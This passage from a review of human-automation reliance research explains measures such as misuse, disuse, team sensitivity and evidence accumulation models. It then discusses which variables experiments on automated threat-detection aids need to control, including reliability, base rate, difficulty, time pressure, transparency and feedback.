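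A reversal rate does not capture the advice's effect when the person and the aid agree. For example, a wrong "Clear" may persuade an unsure operator to stop looking without causing a reversal. Asking for a first judgment also changes the task, because it prevents people from accepting the aid's advice without forming their own view. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure. An operator who sees the alert and the image together does not have to make a judgment first, and may well rely on the aid more.

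### Misuse and disuse

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) uses these formulas for misuse and disuse in a sonar experiment with military personnel. The aid in that experiment circled suspicious objects but gave no explicit all-clears, so the formulas covered only its alarms. Counting only alarms for the invented operator hardly changes misuse (10/16, or 62.5%) but triples disuse to 16.7%, because the 144 correct all-clears are no longer in the denominator. Two laboratories could therefore report quite different rates of disuse for the same operator, depending on whether they count all-clears.

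Misuse rates also tend to be based on very little data. The aid is wrong about only 20 bags, so a 95% confidence interval around the operator's 65% misuse rate runs from roughly 43% to 82%. A more accurate aid makes the estimate less precise, since it gives people fewer errors to accept.

Neither the misuse rate nor the disuse rate means much alone. Someone who accepts everything has 100% misuse and no disuse, and someone who rejects everything has the reverse, but neither can tell good advice from bad. The invented operator accepts 94.4% of right advice and 65% of wrong advice, and the gap between those figures reflects some ability to tell the two apart. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) measures this gap with signal detection theory. It treats "the aid is right" as the signal, so accepting right advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. The operator then has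 a sensitivity of 1.21 and a bias of −0.99, where a negative bias means a tendency to agree.

### Compliance and all-clear acceptance

Compliance and all-clear acceptance come from research on alarms, where the original definitions concerned attention as much as the final answer. Compliance meant turning quickly to the alarm when it sounded, and relying on the alarm's silence meant continuing with other work.

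Boubin, Rusnock and Bindewald (2017), in *Quantifying Compliance and Reliance Trust Behaviors to Influence Trust in Human-Automation Teams*, widened the definitions of compliance and reliance to cover accepting anything the automation does and accepting its inaction. Their 36 participants steered spaceships to planets in a video game, and software drew a route for any ship they had not routed within two seconds. Compliance was the share of the software's routes that participants did not redraw, and reliance was the share of ships they left for the software to route. When the software drew routes in a player's own style, compliance was 79.3% and reliance was 69.5%. When it drew wavy routes that might miss the planet, compliance fell to 63.8% and reliance to 59.5%. But the software ignored other ships, bonuses and penalty zones, so a player who thought a route was fine could still have redrawn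 it because a bonus had just appeared. Boubin and his co-authors point out that a player aiming for the highest score should not accept everything.

A gap between the two rates is not necessarily a bias, because the base rate affects how much an operator should trust each kind of report. The invented operator accepts 97% of all-clears and only 77% of alarms, but the aid's all-clears are right 97% of the time and its alarms only 69%.

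### Response time

Response times can show how hard a person found it to disagree, which choices alone do not. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 36 university students in Taiwan sorted shapes into circles and ellipses while a scripted avatar suggested answers. The avatar was right 82% of the time in one session and 50% in another. Students responded more slowly when its suggestion was wrong, so the advice affected them even on trials where they rejected it.

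Zhang and colleagues also compared the whole spread of response times with and without the aid, using a ratio called the capacity coefficient:

C(t) = ln F(unaided, t) / ln F(aided, t)

F is the share of responses made by time t. If people have made 50% of responses by 600 milliseconds without the aid and 60% with it, the ratio is 0.69/0.51, or about 1.4. Values above 1 mean that the aid makes people more efficient. For the students the ratio was generally around 1 even when the advice was right, so the aid had not made them faster. However, the researchers dropped four students who were wrong more than half the time when the reliable avatar misled them on difficult shapes. They judged that these students were not engaging with the task, but the four may have been the ones who relied on the aid most.

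A fast response can also mean either blind acceptance or an easy image, so researchers need to interpret response time together with accuracy. In the ship-identification task of *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), participants took about 16 steps to find the hostile ship with an aid and 20 without it. People who took more steps were generally more accurate, so participants might have taken fewer steps with the aid because they were rushing. But accuracy was higher with the aid, which makes it more likely that the advice reduced how much they needed to search.

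### Team sensitivity

None of these measures shows whether person and aid together make good decisions. Final accuracy does, but it depends heavily on the base rate. Sensitivity largely avoids this problem:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For a team, the rates come from the person's final decisions. The invented operator ends up reporting 31 of the 40 weapons (30 accepted alarms and 1 overridden all-clear) and 14 of the 160 harmless bags (10 accepted false alarms and 4 overridden all-clears):

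team d′ = z(0.775) − z(0.0875) = 0.76 + 1.36 ≈ 2.11

The aid alone has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives 2.56. By overriding, the operator removed two false alarms on balance and lost five weapons. A companion measure shows which way the team leans:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The aid's c is 0. The team's is 0.30, and a positive value is a reluctance to report threats.

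Two problems often arise in calculating d′. A hit rate of 100% or a false-alarm rate of 0% makes z infinite, so researchers adjust these rates slightly, for instance by replacing 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of trials. The formula also assumes that threats and non-threats produce bell curves of equal width. Researchers cannot check this assumption when threats are rare, so Smith and colleagues used A′, an alternative that runs from 0 to 1 and does not require it.

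### The best a team could do

A team d′ of 2.11 is disappointing next to the aid's 2.56, but a good team ought to beat the aid, and simple geometry gives an upper limit. Suppose the operator's impression of a bag and the aid's reading of it are both numbers. For each source, the numbers for harmless bags and for bags with weapons form two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are d′ apart. Now add the two numbers together, giving the person's a weight of w₁ and the aid's a weight of w₂. The centres of the combined curves are w₁d′(person) + w₂d′(aid) apart. If the two sources err independently, the combined standard deviation is √(w₁² + w₂²), so

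team d′ = [w₁d′(person) + w₂d′(aid)] / √(w₁² + w₂²)

This is largest when each weight is proportional to the d′ of its source. Substituting d′(person) for w₁ and d′(aid) for w₂ gives

ideal d′ = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

An operator who judges about 77% of bags correctly without the aid has a d′ of about 1.5, so the ideal combined d′ is √(1.5² + 2.56²), or about 2.97. A person who gave both sources equal weight would still reach 2.87.

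Two assumptions make this limit too high in practice. The first is that the operator's and the aid's readings are independent. A weapon lying edge-on may be hard for both to recognise, and the more errors they share, the fewer either can correct. If their readings correlated at 0.3 among bags of the same type, the limit would fall to about 2.7.

The other assumption is that the aid shares its reading as a number. An aid that reports only "Threat" or "Clear" throws away the difference between a near-certainty and a borderline case. With such an aid, the best a person can do is demand more or less evidence depending on the report. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the rule, which dates from work by Robinson and Sorkin in 1985:

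β = [1 − P(threat | report)] / P(threat | report)

Here β sets the threshold for answering "threat": the person should do so only if their own evidence is at least β times as likely when there is a threat as when there is none. This assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. After an alarm in the example, β is 0.31/0.69, or 0.44, so the operator should report a weapon even when the image is mild evidence against one. After an all-clear, β is 36, so the operator should override the aid only on very strong evidence. An operator who followed this rule perfectly would be right about 93% of bags and reach a d′ of about 2.6, which is a fairer standard with this aid than 2.97.

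### How far short people fall

Bartlett and McCarley tested people against limits of this kind. They recruited 113 adults at Flinders University in South Australia for three experiments and left out five who could barely do the task alone. Participants played geologists sorting samples of a fictional mineral by judging whether an image of random blue and orange dots had more blue or more orange. Each made 100 decisions alone and 100 with a simulated aid, and learned after each one whether they had been right. Participants were told that the aid was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence.

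The researchers used each person's unaided d′ and the aid's d′ of 3 to predict how well the person would perform under seven ways of combining the two. The last column pools all three experiments, and a positive figure means people did worse than predicted.

| Model | What the person does | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages own evidence and the aid's number, favouring the more sensitive source | 1.00 |
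| Uniform weighting | Averages the two equally | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Adjusts the evidence demanded after each report, as β prescribes | 0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "no" only if both person and aid would | 0.46 |
| Best decides | Always follows whichever of the two is more sensitive | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Settles disagreements at random, siding with the aid 93% of the time | 0.11 |
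| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random, siding with the aid half the time | −0.27 |

The aid did help, raising d′ by 0.54 on average. But people would generally have done better still by copying it on every trial. They came closest to probability matching, under which the team's hit rate is a simple mixture:

team hit rate = R × hit rate(aid) + (1 − R) × hit rate(person)

R is the aid's reliability, and the false-alarm rate follows the same formula. Replacing R with 0.5 gives the coin-flip model. Under these formulas, the invented operator's value of 2.11 falls between coin flipping (about 2.0) and probability matching (about 2.4), so this operator is fairly typical of those in the experiment.

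Participants were probably not matching probabilities, however, because their answers would then have leaned towards the aid's far more strongly than they did. Bartlett and McCarley therefore fitted two more flexible models to the data. In one, people adjust the evidence they demand after each report from the aid, but not necessarily by the right amount. In the other, each person gives way to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however strong their own evidence. The two models fitted about equally well. The researchers preferred the first, under which nearly everyone adjusted in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. They found the second implausible because it required people to be spread evenly between never giving way and always giving way. They suggest that varying how clear the images are would be a better test. If people adjust the evidence they demand,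 they should override the aid mostly when the image is clear.

The aid's numerical ratings made no detectable difference. Sensitivity rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments that included them, and by 0.55 in the one that did not. Participants may have ignored the ratings to save effort, but they were told only that higher meant more likely to be correct, so a rating of 2.14 would have meant little at first. All the comparisons also depend on the assumption that people looked at the images as carefully with the aid as without it. If they relaxed when they had help, some of the shortfall is due to reduced effort rather than poor use of the advice.

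Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, repeated the comparison with coloured X-ray images of luggage. Participants looked for a knife with help from a yes/no aid that was 93% reliable. Across three experiments, the researchers varied when the advice appeared, how certain participants could be about what the target looked like, and how common targets were. Performance was closest to the coin-flip model each time, so people made even poorer use of the aid than they had when sorting dots. The inefficiency is evidently not limited to abstract tasks.

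### Advisor or trigger?

Sensitivity measures how good the final decisions are but not how the advice influenced them. One person may study the scene and treat the aid as a second opinion, while another responds directly to the alert. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities with an evidence accumulation model, which uses both choices and response times. Their participants judged whether pairs of aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other.

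In the model, evidence for each answer builds up at its own rate, and the person gives whichever answer first reaches a threshold. Advice can change the rates in two ways:

rate for the advised answer = unaided rate + excitation

rate for the opposite answer = unaided rate − inhibition

A simplified example without random variation shows why the difference matters. Suppose two aircraft are in conflict, evidence for "conflict" builds at 2 units per second and evidence for "no conflict" at 1.2, and the threshold is 2 units. Without an aid, the person correctly answers "conflict" after one second. Now suppose the aid wrongly advises "no conflict". If the advice only inhibits the opposite answer, slowing it by 0.5 units per second, the person still answers "conflict", but after 1.33 seconds. If it instead excites the advised answer by 1.2 units per second, "no conflict" reaches the threshold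 after 0.83 seconds and the person answers wrongly. Advice can therefore trigger a response if it excites the advised answer enough, but if it only inhibits the opposite answer, the person always needs some evidence from the display before answering.

The researchers estimate the two quantities by comparing aided trials with unaided trials that use matching aircraft. In the group's earlier experiment, *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* (2021), 24 people each made 2,400 decisions, some alone and some with an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the advice worked by inhibition. In the later experiment, people again treated an aid that was right 75% of the time mainly as an advisor. But when the aid was right 95% of the time, they accumulated evidence directly from its advice, and people who did this more also tended to trust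 the aid more. People took longer to correctly reject wrong advice than to decide on matching unaided trials, as expected from the example.

*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (2026) summarises this work as showing that people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better. If so, they are adapting sensibly, though an aid that triggers responses will also trigger some errors. Excitation and inhibition are names for differences between fitted rates, so the interpretation depends on how good the model is. The model is especially useful because it can show that two people with identical misuse rates are using the aid in different ways.

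### When accepting wrong advice is reasonable

The invented operator's results are hard to interpret under the conventional definitions. Misuse of 65% and disuse of 5.6% suggest that the operator relies on the aid too much, and 13 of the operator's 23 errors come from accepting wrong advice. Yet accepting all the advice would have led to only 20 errors, which suggests that the operator should rely on the aid more. Guo and colleagues describe the same contradiction in published experiments. Human-AI teams that do worse than the AI alone seem to rely on it too little, but most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice.

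The conventional definition classifies a decision using information the person did not have, so even a sensible policy of following a good aid produces some misuse. In the example, the perfect operator who follows the β rule would accept about 52% of the aid's wrong advice, so only the remaining 13 points of the invented operator's 65% can count as excess.

Guo and colleagues replace the conventional standard with a rational decision-maker who sees the same evidence and chooses between the person's first judgment and the aid's advice. The baseline is the accuracy of the person or the aid alone, whichever is higher, and is 90% in the example. The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score, about 93%. A person over-relies if they side with the aid in more disagreements than the rational decision-maker would, and under-relies if they side with it in fewer. In the example, the rational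 reversal rate is about 77% and the operator's is 70%, so the operator under-relies despite 65% misuse.

They then split the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from siding with the aid too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. They express both as shares of the gap between baseline and benchmark, but percentage points are easier to follow here. Someone who sided with the aid in 70% of disagreements, but picked the best ones to override, would be right about 92.7% of the time. Reliance loss is therefore about 0.2 points, and the other 4.2 points are discrimination loss. Encouraging this operator to trust the aid a little more would barely improve accuracy by itself, because the operator mainly needs help recognising which reports to doubt.

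The method requires more from the experimenter, who needs a first judgment for every case and an estimate of how informative the person's evidence was. The benchmark is also demanding because it assumes a rational decision-maker who knows exactly how accurate both sources are, which a participant who never receives feedback cannot learn.

Raees and Papangelis take a stricter view of appropriate reliance, arguing that a person who accepts every recommendation from a highly accurate system is merely complying with it, even if performance improves. This objection is fair when an organisation employs the operator specifically to catch the aid's mistakes. But such compliance does not show that the operator reasoned badly, and without the person's unaided accuracy, a reader cannot tell from a published misuse rate whether anyone in that position could have done better.

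## Which variables have to be controlled?

An operator's misuse rate depends on the operator, but also on how often the aid is wrong, how rare threats are, how hard the images are to read and what the experimenter said about the aid beforehand. If two groups differ in one of these as well as in the variable under study, the experimenter can't tell which difference changed their reliance. The robot patrol experiment had no definition of which streets held a threat, so it had no base rate or reliability to control. In most other experiments, researchers can set both.

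### Aid reliability

Researchers usually set reliability by scripting a fixed number of errors, then compare a good aid with a poor one. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) could not clearly show even that people trusted the good aid more, though one would expect people to both trust it more and use it more.

In one study, 22 US Army drone operators carried out a 60-minute mission in a simulator that reproduces the controls of the Army's Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. Their main job was to search a busy civilian area for a high-value target. Meanwhile, an automated system reported the positions of enemy armoured personnel carriers, and the operators had to confirm or deny each report before it disappeared from the screen. The system was 90% accurate for 11 operators and 70% accurate for the other 11, and the rest of the scenario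 was identical for both groups.

Neither of two standard trust questionnaires showed a difference between the groups. The team had planned for an effect of one standard deviation and observed less than a fifth of that. On two individual questions, operators with the better system rated it as more consistent and said they would more readily believe it over themselves when unsure. But two positive results among several measures, from 22 people, are weak evidence.

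The gap in trust also seemed to widen with tiredness, from 0.41 points among the least tired operators to 5.02 among the most tired. Operators took part in the evening, most after a duty day of more than 12 hours. This result is no firmer, because splitting 22 people by reliability and three levels of tiredness leaves fewer than four per group on average.

None of this is good evidence that reliability doesn't matter. The pandemic kept the team from recruiting the 34 operators it wanted, and with 11 in each group it had only about a 60% chance of detecting even the large effect it expected. The team also recorded how often operators clicked on the targets the system suggested, but published only the trust results, so we don't know whether operators used the more reliable system more often.

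Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, tested a wider range of reliability. They asked 36 students at Tsinghua University to sort greyscale images of vehicles into passenger vehicles and others, such as military ones. The students judged 30 images without an aid, then 30 with an aid at each of three reliability levels, and knew the level each time. They rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels.

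| | No aid | 50% reliable | 70% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 95.9% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 96.6% |
| **Completion time (seconds)** | 32.8 | 33.0 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| **Workload (out of 100)** | 33.9 | 35.3 | 31.2 | 25.2 |

The students were significantly faster with the 90% aid than in any other condition, but no more accurate. Xu and colleagues suggest that a reliable aid leads people to accept more of its answers without studying the image.

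The aid labelled every image it presented as a passenger vehicle, so about nine images in ten showed passenger vehicles at 90% reliability, but only half did at 50%. Because the base rate of passenger vehicles rose with reliability, a student who ignored the aid could still have sped up at 90% by getting used to pressing the same key.

The researchers also drew each image at random, so the aid's reliability matched the nominal figure only on average. Over 30 images, a nominal 70% could easily have been between 53% and 87% for a particular student. They chose this method because real recognition software is also unpredictable, but a fixed number of errors in random order would have kept the errors unpredictable and given every student an equally reliable aid.

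### False alarms and misses

Two aids with the same reliability can make different kinds of error. To vary only the kind of error, an experimenter changes how readily the aid reports a threat while holding its sensitivity constant. Knocton and colleagues did this with two versions of a mine detector. In the version with fewer false alarms, 87% of "mine" reports and 80% of all-clears were right. In the other, 79% of "mine" reports and 88% of all-clears were right. A person who paid attention to the detector's record should have doubted the all-clears more in the first version and the "mine" reports more in the second.

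If the experimenter doesn't control the mix of false alarms and misses, a "less reliable" aid may turn out to be one that mostly raises false alarms, and the results won't show how people respond to an aid that mostly misses threats. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, review the reasons to expect the two kinds of error to have different effects. Frequent false alarms can produce the cry-wolf effect, in which people start to ignore alarms, including correct ones. An aid that rarely misses can produce omission errors, in which people stop checking its all-clears and overlook the few threats it fails to report.

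Experimenters also have to control which images the aid gets wrong. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2007 review by Madhavan and Wiegmann, who suggested that people lose more trust when an aid fails on a target they find easy. If most of one aid's errors happen to fall on easy images, participants could therefore trust it less than another aid with the same number of errors.

### Base rate and payoffs

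Take an aid that detects 90% of threats and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless trials. It is right on 90% of trials at any base rate, but the value of its alarms changes enormously:

| Base rate | Threats in 1,000 trials | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | All-clears that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 97% |
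| 2% | 20 | 18 | 98 | 15.5% | 99.8% |

Comparing compliance across experiments with different base rates is risky. Someone who accepts most alarms in a laboratory where half the images contain threats may well reject most of them at an airport, even if their opinion of the aid hasn't changed. In one experiment, Huegli and colleagues set the base rate for bombs at 4.2% and used an aid that detected 75% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 9%. Only 12 of its 46 alarms (26%) were correct.

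When threats are rare, people become less willing to answer "threat". They also decide sooner that there is nothing to find and look directly at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. The base rate can also affect how quickly people respond to a correct warning. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people took 1.67 seconds to respond to a correctly signalled road hazard when half the scenes contained one, and 0.28 seconds when all of them did. These figures come from two separate experiments, so the base rate may not account for the whole difference.

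Testing realistic base rates takes many trials. To see how people respond to 20 misses by the aid in the table, an experimenter needs 400 trials at a base rate of 50% and 10,000 at 2%. That is a good reason to choose 50%, but compliance measured at 50% doesn't generalize to a checkpoint.

Payoffs determine whether a doubtful alarm is worth acting on. For a person with nothing but the alarm to go by, reporting a threat is the better choice when

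cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > false alarms / correct alarms

At a base rate of 20%, the right-hand side is 80/180, or 0.44, so the person should accept the alarm even if the two errors are equally costly. At 2%, it is 98/18, or 5.4, so overriding every alarm would be sensible in a task that penalises both errors equally, but reckless if a missed bomb is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary search. If the experimenter doesn't state the costs, participants will supply their own, and a professional screener may assume quite different costs from those a student assumes.

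Pay has to be controlled because, if it differs between conditions, its effect could be mistaken for an effect of the aid. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants working without an aid missed more targets when targets were rarer, and rewards reduced this effect.

### Task difficulty

Huegli and colleagues tested how difficulty affects the use of advice. They recruited 100 certified screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 98. All the threats were hidden inside electrical devices, such as notebook computers or kettles. Some screeners saw the devices in trays, with an aid that drew a red frame around possible explosives. Others had the same aid but saw the devices packed inside bags, which made their contents harder to see. A comparison group saw the trays without the aid. The screeners had 15 seconds for each of 384 images, 16 of which contained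 a bomb. The aid framed 12 of the bombs.

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct alarms accepted** | 58% | 46% |
| **False alarms accepted** | 13% | 8% |
| **All-clears accepted when there was a bomb** | 60% | 82% |
| **All bombs found (calculated from the other rows)** | 54% | 39% |

The aid alone would have found 75% of the bombs. Huegli and colleagues conclude that with difficult images, screeners ignored more correct alarms and relied too much on all-clears. They recommend a further search of every bag that sets off an alarm, whatever the screener thinks of the image.

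The recommendation follows from the low detection rates, but the explanation is less certain. The experiment had no group that inspected packed bags without the aid. Screeners who ignored the red frames would produce the same pattern if they found fewer bombs in cluttered images and so answered "threat" less often. The unaided group found fewer bombs in trays than the aided group did, so it missed almost half of them or more. The aided screeners' 60% miss rate for unframed bombs in trays is therefore weak evidence that the all-clears misled them.

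When difficulty isn't the variable under study, experimenters try to keep it constant across conditions. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, show how hard this is. They built three ship-surveillance scenarios for later experiments with an AI adviser and first ran them without the adviser. The final sample was 35 people recruited at Université Laval, mostly students. In each 12-minute scenario, participants classified 30 vessels by counting suspicious features, such as a disabled identification signal. Up to two features meant "friendly", three or four meant "uncertain", and five to seven meant "suspect". The features changed twice, so participants had to keep checking.

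The three scenarios had different stories but the same rules and timing. Participants' ratings of workload and confidence did not differ significantly between scenarios, but their accuracy did, at 79.6%, 77.0% and 84.9%. If the researchers had used the adviser only in the easiest scenario and compared the results with those from the hardest, the adviser would have appeared to raise accuracy by about eight percentage points even if its advice had been useless. Rotating the adviser through all three scenarios would avoid this. Matching tasks by questionnaire alone is also risky, because people may not notice that one scenario is harder.

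Participants may also react to how difficult they believe a task is. Zhang and colleagues describe a visual-search experiment by Schwark and others in which people used an aid more when the experimenters called the task difficult, whether or not it was. When the tasks labelled difficult also carried higher rewards, people tended to rely more on themselves.

### Time pressure, workload and stress

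Time pressure and workload have to be controlled because both affect whether a person can check the aid's advice. Experimenters create time pressure with a deadline and workload with extra tasks. In *The Effects of System Reliability and Task Uncertainty*, Liu, Jaramillo and Vincenzi used both in a drone simulation, giving participants five seconds to check the automation's identifications in each image while they performed three other tasks. If one group has less time than another, its members may accept more advice because they can't inspect the evidence, and an experimenter who overlooks the time difference may mistake this for greater trust in the aid.

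McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, cite an experiment by Rice and Keller in which time pressure increased reliance. Greater reliance does not necessarily mean that people and the aid together perform as well as they could. Zhang and colleagues report that in work by Rieger and Manzey, the aid's advice offset some of the harm from time pressure, but people using the aid still did worse than the aid alone.

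A deadline can also cause stress, which may have its own effects. McGuire and Bernkopf tried to separate the effects of stress from those of the deadline by inducing stress before the task instead of during it. They tested 75 active-duty military personnel and 5 civilians at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Half went through a standard laboratory procedure that exposes people to social judgement in a situation they can't control, and the rest went through a harmless version. Anxiety scores and levels of the stress hormone cortisol showed that the procedure had caused stress.

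Participants made 100 predictions of the next number in a sequence of 1s, 2s and 3s. After each prediction, one of two AI partners gave its own, and the participant made a final choice. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but the experimenters described both as about 90% reliable. Every correct answer earned 40 cents. Half the participants knew this and saw their earnings during the task, while the others learned about the payment only later.

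When participants disagreed with a partner, they switched to its answer more often if it was the reliable one. Stress and knowledge of the payment had no significant overall effect on reliance. The researchers had expected stress to increase reliance, reasoning that stressed people think less deliberately. Stressed participants reported more trust in both partners, which is another case of trust changing without a matching change in reliance.

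The results for the 63 men were more complicated. Among men who did not know about the payment, those under stress relied on the good partner less than unstressed men did. Among stressed men, those who knew about the payment relied on the good partner more than those who did not. Each combination of conditions had only about 16 men, and the researchers had not predicted this pattern, so the finding needs replication. The display is also a problem, because people can see from a growing total when they have been right. The informed participants may have judged the good partner more accurately because they had better feedback, not because they were more motivated.

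McGuire and Bernkopf also treat a reliance rate close to the partner's reliability as a sign of good judgement, but a person who sides with a 60% partner in 60% of disagreements is only matching probabilities. Without other clues about which answer is right, that person would do better to side every time with whoever is more accurate, themselves or the partner. The number task also involves no threat, so the experiment is better evidence about stress and advice in general than about fear of missing a bomb.

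### Transparency messages

A transparency message is text that explains the basis for the aid's judgement, and some experimenters use graphics for the same purpose. If the messages differ between conditions, participants may differ in what they know about the task as well as about the aid. For example, a message that mentions a weapon in a bag gives participants a reason to look for one, so they may do better at the task without getting better at judging when to trust the aid.

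*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment that largely avoids this problem. The participants were 193 students and members of the public in Western Australia. On each of 120 trials, they chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. Hazards along the route, such as thunderstorms, changed these values. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right either 65% or 90% of the time. It counted as wrong whenever it ignored a hazard or miscalculated the hazard's effect, even if it still recommended the correct vehicle.

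All participants could see the hazards on a map and the aid's final scores in a graph. Half also saw which hazards the aid had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each, so an omitted hazard appeared as a missing symbol. These extra graphics mainly showed how the aid reached its scores and gave little new evidence about the mission.

The fuller display helped people accept good advice. With the basic display, participants did worse on correct recommendations from the 65% aid than on those from the 90% aid, by about one standard deviation. With the fuller display, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Participants with the fuller display also took 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 18.0 seconds for those with the basic display. They reported a lower workload, but their trust ratings were no higher.

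The researchers say this ended the disuse caused by low reliability, but their scoring was stricter than the usual definition of disuse. Participants had to accept the right vehicle and correctly say whether the aid's information was accurate. Someone who accepted good advice but missed a small error in the aid's arithmetic scored nothing. The 65% aid made more of these errors, so part of the original difference probably arose because participants failed to check the arithmetic, not because they refused the advice.

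The fuller display did not reduce misuse of the 90% aid. Participants rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 67% with the basic one. With the fuller display, they rejected more of the wrong recommendations (76%) when the aid was only 65% reliable. People may not study an explanation closely when the aid is nearly always right. The evidence for this is weak, because a 90% aid makes at most 12 wrong recommendations in 120 trials, and the statistical test for this interaction between transparency and reliability found no clear effect.

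### What people know when they decide

In some experiments, people give a judgement before they see the advice, while in others the advice and the evidence appear together. If this procedure differed between conditions, the group that answered first would seem more independent, because a first judgement forces people to look at the evidence. People may also change their minds just because they get a second chance, so a careful design includes some trials with two answers and no advice in between. The order may matter less for how well people combine the advice with the evidence. In the baggage experiments by Boskemper and others, participants used the aid poorly regardless of when the advice appeared.

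Feedback determines what people can learn about the aid. Without it, they may judge the aid by how often it agrees with them, which makes differences in reliability look smaller than they are. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and makes errors independently of the aid. An aid that is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 66% of trials, and one that is right 65% of the time will agree on 56%. A 25-point difference in reliability then looks like a 10-point difference. If an experiment without feedback finds that reliability hardly affects trust, the reason may be that participants couldn't see the difference.

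Studies differ in when they give participants feedback. Participants in the vehicle-selection experiment learned after every trial whether they and the aid had been right. The airport screeners received feedback during 56 practice trials and none afterwards, and Knocton and colleagues gave it only in a training block without the aid. Constant feedback makes the aid's reliability easier to learn but is unrealistic for most threat analysis.

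People also start with expectations based on what the experimenter tells them. Zhang and colleagues describe a warehouse simulation by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which participants were told that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was right 75% of the time for everyone. Those told 60% or 75% later underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% gave more accurate estimates. Even people given the correct figure can underestimate an aid, perhaps because they remember its errors better than its successes.

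Knocton and colleagues tested disclosure by telling half their participants the detector's false-alarm rate before each block. Informed participants trusted the detector more. Unlike uninformed participants, they were also about equally willing to answer "mine" whether the rate was 12% or 24%. The information seems to have helped people apply a consistent standard, but it didn't make them better at telling mines from other objects.

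An aid's description can be confounded with its reliability. In the vehicle-selection experiment, the researchers called the 65% aid "only reasonably reliable" and the 90% aid "highly reliable". The difference in trust between the groups (2.30 versus 3.14 on a five-point scale) may be partly a response to those words. McGuire and Bernkopf avoided this by describing their two AI partners identically, which meant misleading participants about one of them.

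### Trial order and the unaided baseline

An aid that fails on the first three trials makes a different impression from one that fails on the last three. Randomising the trial order stops this from favouring one condition on average, and yoking controls for it more exactly. In a yoked design, each participant in one condition has a partner in every other condition who sees the trials in the same order. The vehicle-selection researchers used this method, and 90 of their 120 trials were identical for both levels of reliability.

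Order also affects whether people can tell a good aid from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues first had students use an 82% aid and a 50% aid in separate sessions. In another experiment, they mixed aids of different reliability at random from trial to trial. Reliability then affected performance less, and the correctness of each piece of advice affected it more. People may need several consecutive trials with one aid to judge how reliable it is, so mixing aids can hide an effect of reliability that would appear if each aid had its own block of trials.

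An unaided baseline shows what people would have done without advice, but the result can depend on when in the session it is measured. Knocton and colleagues included two unaided blocks at different points in the session. Participants' accuracy rose from 70% in the first to 84% in the second because the novices had learned to recognise mines. Their accuracy was 81% and 82% with the two versions of the detector. The detector would therefore seem to have raised accuracy by more than ten points if compared with only the first unaided block, but to have been slightly harmful if compared with only the second.

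Practice may explain a surprising result in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Using a straight-line fit, they estimated that an aid saves time once its reliability exceeds about 54%. They note that this is well below the threshold in a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that an aid becomes better than none at about 70%. But every student did the unaided block first, so they were more practised in the aided ones. If practice alone saved two seconds out of 33, the same equation would give a threshold of 68%.

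A baseline can also reveal habits that look like responses to advice. Schulze and colleagues' participants had no adviser, yet they classified 25% to 40% of the suspect vessels as something less threatening, depending on the scenario. Only about 4% to 7% of the vessels they called "suspect" were not suspect. If an adviser had correctly labelled the suspect vessels and participants had downgraded them just as often, an experimenter without a baseline would have recorded the downgrading as disuse.

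### Usual settings

| Variable | Usual settings | Error that the control prevents |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid reliability** | A fixed number of scripted errors, often 90% right versus 60–70% | Giving participants in one condition aids of different quality |
| **Error type** | Separate false-alarm and miss rates, with sensitivity held constant | Treating a reaction to false alarms as a reaction to errors in general |
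| **Transparency messages** | The same evidence in every condition, with or without the aid's working | Mistaking better information about the task for better use of the aid |
| **Base rate** | 50% in many laboratories, 2–4% where airports insert test threats | Mistaking reasonable doubt about alarms for distrust |
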